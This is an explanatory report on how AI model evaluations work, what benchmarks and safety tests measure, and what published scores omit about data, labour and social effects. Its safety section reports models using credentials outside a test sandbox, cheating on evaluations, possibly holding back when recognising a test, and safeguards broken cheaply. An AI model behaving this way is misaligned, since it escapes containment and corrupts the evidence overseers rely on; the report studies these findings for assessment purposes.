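# Model evaluations as a transparency tool for AI systems, and what they leave out about society

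## What is a model evaluation, and what does publishing it make visible?

A model evaluation is a systematic test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model does under stated conditions. Testers give the model a set of inputs, such as exam questions, programming tasks or requests for dangerous instructions, and score its responses. The companies that develop AI models often publish scores when they release a new model, and outside researchers publish more afterwards. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, note that everyone from policymakers to ordinary users relies on disclosed results instead of running their own tests. It therefore matters what those results measure.

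### Models, systems and tests

Much of the current debate concerns foundation models, which are general-purpose models that a developer trains on broad data and that many companies then build products on. An AI system is a model together with the product, instructions, tools, safeguards and people around it. If a pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website, the model is the software that writes the answers, probably rented from a developer. The system is the whole assistant that customers use, including the model, the pharmacy's written instructions to it, a database of medicine leaflets, a filter for certain topics, and a pharmacist who takes over when a question gets hard.

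If the pharmacy puts 300 customer questions to the assistant and has a pharmacist mark the answers, it has run an evaluation. If it then gives the same questions to five rival models and marks them the same way, it has a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. A capability evaluation measures how well a model can do a kind of task, such as reading a dosage table. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or does cause harm, or whether its safeguards hold. For example, the pharmacy might pay someone to spend a day trying to talk the assistant into explaining how to get opioids without a prescription.

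Published tests follow the same pattern on a larger scale. *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes the company's experience with two well-known ones. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a capability benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 tasks ranging from mathematics to law, and the score is the share of right answers. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a safety test, measures how far a model relies on stereotypes about protected groups, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0, which pleased the team until a colleague who had helped develop the test asked whether the models were answering the questions at all. They were not, so the score was technically correct but worthless as a measure of fairness.

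Capability and safety evaluations overlap, because a model that can do something harmful is a risk even if it rarely does it. Two tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, illustrate this. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested the model on 1,829 already public software vulnerabilities, and it rediscovered 89.6% of them. This test measures capability, but the result also matters for safety because attackers look for vulnerabilities too. Anthropic also put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and gave it more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios. This second test mainly measures what the model does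 when it has the chance to escape.

Results also depend on whether testers examine the model or the system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security. The 89.6% figure for Mythos is therefore poor evidence of what a member of the public can get out of Fable. Instructions also affect how a model behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, the company's chat site, where the product adds safety instructions to the conversation.

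### Transparency for whom

People in the field usually describe publishing test results as a form of transparency. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023), a paper on the large language models behind chatbots, defines transparency as enabling the relevant people to form an appropriate understanding of what a model or system can do, where it fails, how it works, and how to use or control its outputs. Under this definition, a disclosure should be judged by whether it helps a particular person do a particular thing.

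Someone who asks a chatbot for a silly poem may need almost no information about the model, but a software developer choosing a model for a product needs to know how it performs on that product's tasks. *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an executive deciding whether to deploy a model across an organisation, who might get more from a short document about the model than from a breakdown of which inputs mattered most in five individual predictions. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her books needs a list of the books used in training, which an accuracy score doesn't provide.

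Liao and Vaughan sort the existing methods into four approaches:

- **Model reporting.** A developer writes down facts about a model, such as its intended uses, its inputs and outputs, the training algorithm and the training data.
- **Publishing evaluation results.** The developer, an auditor or an outside researcher releases test scores, either inside a model report or separately.
- **Providing explanations.** Someone gives an account of how a model arrives at its outputs, by exposing its inner workings or by approximating them afterwards.
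- **Communicating uncertainty.** The product indicates how far to rely on a particular output, perhaps with a probability or a hedging phrase.

Explaining a language model's answers and measuring its uncertainty are both harder than they look. A chatbot will give a reason when asked, but the reason may not match the process that produced the answer. Liao and Vaughan reprint a case involving GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When asked which professions take a feminine form by default in Portuguese, it listed "teacher" among others. In a new session, it translated "teacher" with the masculine noun and justified this by saying that the default is usually masculine. As for uncertainty, the probability that a language model assigns to a word measures how likely the model is to write that word, not how likely the answer is to be true. A model can therefore look unsure merely because a correct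 answer can be worded in several ways.

An evaluation summarises many outputs, produced under conditions that the testers chose, but does not explain why the model produced them. An explanation or an uncertainty estimate usually concerns one output that a user is looking at, although some explanation methods aim to describe a model's overall logic. Evaluations also differ from model reporting, in which readers normally depend on the developer for facts such as where the training data came from. A test requires only access to the model, so an outsider can run it even on a proprietary model whose internals and training data the developer keeps secret. This is a considerable advantage, although the outsider observes only outputs and has to infer everything else.

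### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

The idea of releasing a model with a standard document of test results goes back to 2018, when two partly overlapping groups of researchers made linked proposals, one for models and one for data. Both proposals responded to failures discovered only after companies had put their products into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote both proposals, then showed that three commercial programs for classifying gender were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women.

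Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model should come with a one- or two-page record called a model card. The core of the card was disaggregated results, which testers break down by group or condition instead of giving one average. These were to include combinations such as age and gender, because a model can do well on women overall and on older people overall but still fail older women. They pointed to car safety, where testers began using dummies modelled on a typical woman's body only once research had shown that side-on crashes seriously injured women's heads more often than men's. They intended the card for engineers comparing models, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and people affected by a model who might use the information to seek a remedy.

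The companion proposal, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), deals with data. It borrows the idea from the electronics industry, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet for a dataset would answer questions about how its creators acquired the data, whether the people in it knew and consented, whether they could later withdraw consent, and how much the creators paid any crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay, such as labelling images). A datasheet is still the creators' own statement, and Gebru and colleagues say explicitly that it does not verify or prove what the dataset contains.

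Mitchell and colleagues meant the model card to work together with the data documentation, which would cover who had labelled the data and for what pay. Their card template includes a section on training data, but they warn that this "may not be possible to provide in practice". This division was sensible as long as developers produced both documents, but only the card became close to routine. Reuel and colleagues observe that model and system cards are now, to some extent, a standard way to report on models, while other frameworks have seen limited uptake. They think this is probably because developers worry about revealing potentially unlawful uses of data.

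System cards date from 2022, when Meta published *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues. The paper proposed them as an overview of a system's components, how these interact, and how the system uses data and protected information. Their original purpose was fairly modest. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) discusses them in the context of the ranking and recommendation software behind its products, which everyday users find hard to understand.

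Developers of foundation models now use the same name for a much longer document. Anthropic's card of September 2026, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, runs to more than 200 pages, nearly all of them about evaluations. Its account of the training data and process is less than a page, and the passage on crowd workers is two sentences long. The next version came out in November, and the blogger thezvi found no meaningful differences between its summary of model training and those in earlier cards (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Judging by this example, nearly all of the document's growth, from two pages eight years earlier, has been in test results.

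### The chain from data to effects

A model is one link in a chain that runs from the resources used to make it, through the products companies build on it, to the people who use those products and the effects on everyone else. Different parties often control different links. As Liao and Vaughan point out, one company may train a model, another may adapt it with specialised data, and a third may have access to it only through a paid online interface. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of disclosure, covers the whole chain, while tests of a model's behaviour cover much less of it.

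| Part of the chain | What belongs to it | What testers observe |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream resources | Training data, paid work on the data, computing, energy, money | Nothing directly, though pieces of training text may reappear in outputs |
| Model | The trained model itself | Its outputs on the inputs they choose |
| System | Instructions, tools, filters, substitute models, human staff | The product's outputs, provided they test the product |
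| Use and effects | Users, other people affected, workplaces, institutions | Nothing, unless they study people as well as outputs |

A model's test results do not automatically apply to a product built on it, or to people's use of that product. Liao and Vaughan give the example of a search engine built on a language model. The search engine's developers may want to know how the underlying model performed in tests when they are deciding what to build. An auditor checking whether the finished search engine meets a legal standard may find those results irrelevant, because the company has since adapted the model and added other software around it. Anyone who wants to know whether the search engine is useful to its users has to study people using it.

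*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) divides the field into two levels, a division that later work has taken up. The framework came out of workshops with experts from industry, academia, civil society and government. The first level covers what evaluators can examine in a base system (a model and its components, including the training data) before anyone has settled on an application. It has seven categories: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, disparate performance (a system working better for some groups than for others), privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the labour of preparing data and moderating content. The second level covers effects on people and society, grouped into trust and autonomy, inequality and violence, concentration of authority, labour and creativity,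 and the wider environment.

The term "base system" covers more than a test of the model can detect. Testers can look for stereotypes or uneven performance by comparing the model's outputs for different inputs, and they can investigate privacy in part by trying to make the model reproduce its training text. But questioning the model cannot establish how much electricity its training used or what the people who labelled the data earned. For data labour, Solaiman and colleagues recommend that developers document workers' pay and instructions, and that outsiders assess working conditions against published standards such as the Fairwork Principles. They call this evaluation too, but it involves checking records and workplaces, and it depends on someone keeping the records and letting others see them. Reuel and colleagues conclude that only developers can report with authority on the origins of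 data, moderation labour, costs and infrastructure.

The societal level requires different methods. Solaiman and colleagues suggest, for example, repeated surveys of how far people trust AI outputs, and counts of how many surveillance systems organisations have deployed. Bias connects the two levels. Testers can measure whether a model associates certain jobs with men without knowing who will use the model. Researchers would need to study employers, applicants and hiring decisions to show that the association contributes to discrimination in hiring. Solaiman and colleagues accept that tests without a context of use give only narrow insights, but argue that some patterns are unacceptable in any context and that it is better to find these before release.

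This is a reasonable defence of testing models, and it also indicates how much readers have to rely on published scores. Most of what developers disclose is test results about the model itself, while many of the questions that writers, data workers, patients and regulators ask are about the data and labour used to build it and the effects of its use. How much can a test result establish about the model, and what, if anything, can a reader infer from it about these other matters?

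## What does a capability evaluation tell people who build with a model?

A capability evaluation gives people who build with a model an estimate of how often the model will succeed at one kind of task under certain conditions. The testers choose the tasks and the conditions, and their choices can change the result a lot. Suppose the pharmacy chain operates in Kenya, where customers write to it in English and Swahili, and wants to know whether a model can answer their questions about doses.

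### From an ability to a score

The testers first define the ability they want to measure. "Knows about medicines" is too vague to test, so they might choose "states the correct dose, given a leaflet and a customer's question," because two pharmacists would usually agree on whether an answer is right.

They then choose the tasks, ideally from the work the model will do. The data company Snowflake did this to compare coding agents, which are models that write and run software over many steps. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* explains that the projects behind SWE-bench, a popular public benchmark, have about 3,000 source files each, while Snowflake's main codebase has 63,000. The company therefore built a benchmark from 65 changes its engineers had made. It kept a task only if the accompanying tests failed on the old code and passed after the engineers' change. Using private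 code also makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training.

The testers also have to fix the exact model version and the settings, such as the wording of the prompt, the tools available and the limit on time or computing. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Anthropic found that relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change accuracy by about 5%. Some developers also raised their MMLU scores by showing the model worked examples first or having it reason step by step. These are forms of elicitation, the use of prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training to bring out a model's best performance. For agents, the settings also include the number of steps allowed. On the coding benchmark described in Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, the testers raised this limit from 250 to 500 for newer models, so if a newer model beats an older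 one, some of the gain may come from the extra steps.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first tries out a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose the supporting software and fix spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair. Staff also look for reward hacks, in which a model gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

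There are several ways to score the responses:

- **Exact answer.** A program compares the response with a key. This is cheap and consistent, and it suits multiple-choice questions and sums.
- **Software test.** A program runs the code that the model wrote. On the benchmark in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a change counts as a success only if tests that used to fail now pass and tests that used to pass still do.
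- **Human or model grader.** A person, or another AI model, marks the response, often against a list of criteria. This works for open-ended tasks, but graders differ. Anthropic found that judgements by crowdworkers varied with their creativity, their motivation and their ability to spot flaws.

The pharmacy can use exact answers for most of its questions, since a dose is a number and a unit.

### What the average hides

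The last steps are to combine the marks into a score and state how uncertain it is. For example, the pharmacy might test the model on 1,000 questions, 900 in English and 100 in Swahili, and find that it gets 800 right.

| Questions | Number | Correct | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 756 | 84% | ±2.4 points |
| Swahili | 100 | 44 | 44% | ±9.7 points |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | ±2.5 points |

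The margins reflect sampling error. The 1,000 questions are a sample of all the questions customers might ask, and a different 1,000 would have given a slightly different score. For a score p on n questions, the 95% margin is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.8 and n = 1,000, this is 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. If the testers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate.

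The Swahili margin is four times as wide because there are so few Swahili questions. Even so, the gap between the languages is 40 points, give or take 10, which chance cannot plausibly explain. A reader who saw only "80%, ±2.5" would not know that the model gets more than half of the Swahili questions wrong. The average also depends on the mix of questions. If half of the chain's customers write in Swahili, the same model will answer only 64% of customers' questions correctly. These are the practical reasons for including disaggregated results on every model card, as Mitchell and colleagues wanted.

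Narrowing the Swahili margin to 2.5 points would take about 1,500 Swahili questions, because halving a margin requires four times as many questions. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If the testers wrote five questions about each of 20 leaflets, one confusing leaflet could lead to five wrong answers, and the true margin would be wider than 10 points. The margin also doesn't account for badly chosen questions. If the testers translated the Swahili questions from English, the score may be a poor guide to how the model handles what Kenyan customers write.

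### One attempt or several

The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its result. If a model succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 30% of single attempts would therefore succeed at least once in five attempts with probability 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, and its developer could truthfully publish either figure.

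Snowflake reports both the share of all attempts that passed and the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three attempts. The second figure is useful when someone can recognise a good attempt. For example, a programmer with reliable software tests can run an agent five times and keep a version that passes. The first figure is more useful to a pharmacy whose customers ask about doses, because each customer gets only one answer.

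In practice, repeated attempts at a task are rarely independent, because some tasks are beyond a given model. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts per task would solve 98% of the tasks. Because the model always failed on a third of them, the real figure could not be much above two thirds.

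### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's best-known measure expresses ability in hours of human work. To obtain it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating success to length. In its usual form, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

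1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, and METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than people.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

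A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, so people who build with it can't count on getting work of that length back finished. The length of task it completes more dependably can be far shorter. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. A curve through those two points gives about 70% success on one-hour tasks and reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That last number is too rough to take literally, but it helps explain why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

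The figures in hours are also rough. In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) notes that correcting one statistical mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks the analysis to account for failed human attempts, which raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. It was more sensitive to the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 had fallen from 165 days to 131 when it enlarged its task set.

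The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can make it slightly harder or much harder for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest difference in time horizon is weak evidence for choosing between two models, but the rapid overall growth in time horizons is much better established.

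The tasks are more clearly defined than most jobs. METR designs them to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

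### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even in programming, passing the tests is a lower standard than doing the job well. METR (2026) examined AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. It found that open-source maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into a project's shared code, would reject roughly half of them. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and unlike human contributors they could not revise their work after feedback. METR therefore treats the result as a warning against reading benchmark scores naively, not as a fixed limit on what the agents could do.

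Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent receives a project's code and one issue to resolve, and works alone. Hidden tests and the maintainer's criteria then determine the grade. The criteria include whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions.

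Some criteria are blocking, so a change that fails any of them scores zero. Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria per task. Many of the criteria cover requirements that aren't stated in the instructions. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a careful programmer would fix both.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it released that model in November. These percentages are average grades, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. A change that fails a blocking criterion scores zero and no change can score more than 100%, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's changes must have passed the blocking criteria, and the true share is probably higher.

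The harder version also separates the models more. Cognition gives scores on both versions for eight models, which spanned 11 points on version 1.1, from 43.9% to 54.6%, and 28 points on version 2.0. One model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth. A team that had picked it based on the earlier results might have chosen differently four months later, although the model was the same. Cognition has a commercial interest in coding agents, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, but its grading criteria are far closer to what a software team cares about than a simple pass or fail.

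### Using the results

**Choosing a model.** Snowflake tested several combinations of model and agent software on its 65 tasks, including its own agent, Cortex Code. With the model opus-5, an experimental mode of Cortex Code solved 62 tasks at least once in three attempts, the most of any combination. But with 65 tasks, the margin of error for a score around 80% is almost 10 points, so a lead of two or three tasks is weak evidence that one combination is better. Snowflake reports that this mode matched the pass rate of three rivals running the same model, at the lowest cost. When scores are this close, price is a sensible way to decide. The comparison also gave Snowflake's engineers results on their own code, for a product they were still developing, which no public leaderboard could provide.

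A high general ranking does not guarantee that a model is good enough for a particular employer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index.

**Checking an update.** A product team that keeps its test questions can rerun them whenever the developer releases a new version of the model. Suppose the pharmacy does this and the score rises from 80% to 82%. In English, the new version corrects 47 of the old version's wrong answers but gets 15 questions wrong that the old version got right. In Swahili, it corrects only 3 and gets another 15 wrong, so its score there drops from 44% to 32% and the service gets worse for Swahili speakers, even though the overall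 score rose.

Comparing the versions question by question also makes the drop easier to detect. If the pharmacy had used 100 fresh Swahili questions for the new version, the margin on the difference would be about 13 points, and a fall of 12 could be chance. With the same 100 questions, only the 18 whose result changed affect the difference, and the margin shrinks to about 8 points. Snowflake tested changes to its own product the same way, by running two modes of Cortex Code on identical tasks. The comparison works only if everything else stays the same, because a longer step limit or a corrected scoring program can shift a score even when the model has not changed.

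A capability evaluation can help people who build with a model decide where to check its work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete tasks inside the company without human help. In October 2026, they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The breakdown by type of task is more useful for planning, because the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the software that serves models to users. Snowflake found a similar split in its own code. Agents passed 80% of attempts at changes in Java alone, but 55% when a change involved both Java and C++.

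A builder can use such figures to predict where errors will be most common, but not to identify which outputs contain them. If an agent succeeds at 79 tasks out of 100 and its failures look like successes, someone still has to check all 100. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports this problem at OpenAI, where work that looks finished can need substantial correction. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be and how easily a reviewer can spot it, and the pharmacy has to judge both for itself. The model's accuracy in English is 84%, so about one in six answers gives a customer the wrong dose, and a pharmacist needs to approve every answer in either language. In Swahili, where most drafts are wrong, the pharmacist may find it quicker to write the answer from scratch.

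## What can a safety evaluation show, and what can it rule out?

The pharmacy's accuracy test covers honest mistakes in answers to sincere questions. Before the chain puts the assistant on its website, it also needs separate tests for dangerous and dishonest behaviour. These check whether the underlying model could explain how to forge a convincing prescription, whether the assistant ever ticks "leaflet checked" without opening the leaflet when it processes refill requests on its own, and whether its filters and instructions still work when a customer tries to trick it.

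These are questions about ability, tendency and safeguards, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. A model that knows how to forge a prescription may refuse every request to help with it, and an assistant that no customer can trick may still skip the leaflets. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security start-up launched in December 2026, uses much the same division, covering how people could misuse models, how well safeguards hold up, and how agents behave while working for users.

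| Question | What testers do | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: can the model do something dangerous? | Switch off the safeguards and help the model do its best | Which protections the developer needs before release, or whether to release at all |
| Tendency: does it misbehave when nobody asks it to? | Give it ordinary work with chances to cheat or overstep | How much access and independence to allow, and how closely to monitor |
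| Safeguards: do they hold? | Attack the product as a determined user would | Who may use the product, and with which filters |

Testers looking for a dangerous ability want the model's best performance, so they give it tools, time and repeated attempts. Testers studying tendencies want its usual behaviour, and a hint that someone is watching can spoil the result. A test of safeguards requires the attacker to perform well.

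### Thresholds for release

Some developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance and tie extra precautions to them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

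Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level after preliminary tests, and it expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls. Acting when a level cannot be ruled out is more cautious than waiting for proof that the model has reached it. If proof were required, a developer could keep a model classified below the threshold by testing it badly.

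The models went on the market even though they had reached the threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI rated the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical when it launched the model in November. Once a developer releases a model with a dangerous ability, public safety depends heavily on the safeguards, and none is known to be unbreakable. In December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that every system its testers had examined was open to some kind of bypass. However, the time they needed to find a general way round a model's rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

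It therefore makes sense to measure how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimates how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

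### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model completes a dangerous task, it can do that task, at least with the tools and time it had in the test. The main exception is when the model succeeded by cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Testers therefore have to check for reward hacks, as METR does, before counting a success.

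When a model fails an evaluation, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. A failed result also goes out of date quickly. No model could complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. Then a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, under the same name, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported. On an easier simulation, the newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

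Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how hard it is to say where a model's ability ends. Irregular, an outside tester, sorted its hacking challenges into four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved none at the top level, Elite, but it did better on Hard challenges (39%) than on Medium ones (30%). The levels evidently reflect only roughly how difficult the challenges are for the model, so its failure to solve any Elite challenges gives only a rough idea of its limits.

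To conclude from a failed test that a model is safe to release, one has to assume all of the following:

- The testers gave the model tools, time and money at least equal to what a determined attacker would provide.
- The model made a real attempt, and did not refuse, stop early or hold back because it recognised a test.
- The tasks represent the danger well enough that a model that fails them would also fail at other routes to the same harm.
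- The testers ran enough attempts to catch a success that comes only occasionally.
- The scoring caught every success.
- The released product is no more capable than the version in the test, and users will not make it so with better tools, expert help or further training.

Testers can support some of these assumptions with evidence, for example by raising the budget until results stop improving, but others remain matters of judgement. The assumption about scoring also applies to tests of tendency. NIST, the US standards agency, says that people confirmed every case of cheating in evaluations that it reports, but warns that the software that searched the records may have missed others.

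### A test on a simulated company network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The designers had planted a weak point for models to find in earlier simulations, but not in this one. The models' only objective was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and they received no instructions on how to do it.

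AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with a median cost of $429, and an unrelated technical fault cut a twelfth run short. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a dependable ability, because a model with a true success rate below 78% in this setting would have less than a 5% chance of achieving them.

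Two conditions of the test limit how far the result applies outside the simulation. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what the public could do with the released products. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, although they had no login details. In effect they started inside the network, so the test doesn't establish that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

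Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the test network ran automated protection software, but that no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later. The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services.

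Some of the differences make real networks easier targets. Zero Energy had no real users to make mistakes and no ageing software, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it may be more secure than many live networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or could evade a capable security team. But Haigh also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

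AISI treats its results as a minimum because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results mainly address the part of the rating's definition about attacking a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. Tests on a single simulated network are much weaker evidence about whether the models can find unknown flaws across many real systems.

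### How much can a clean record rule out?

Many dangerous failures are rare, and a test may simply be too small to catch them. Suppose the pharmacy's testers hold 1,000 conversations with the assistant and it never gives dangerous advice. If its true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

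(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If the true failure rate were higher than 0.3%, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 trials. They cannot rule out a lower rate. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, at 95% confidence.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Possible failures a day in 1 million comparable conversations |
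|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | up to 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | up to 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | up to 1 |

The last column gives upper limits, not predictions, and the true number could be zero. But if the assistant fails once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations would find no failures about 90% of the time, while a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 failures daily.

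The bound is weaker if the trials are not independent. If the testers wrote 50 scenarios and ran each 20 times, they would also have 1,000 clean conversations. In the worst case, where every repeat of a scenario turns out the same way, they would have only 50 independent observations, and the bound would rise from 0.3% to almost 6%.

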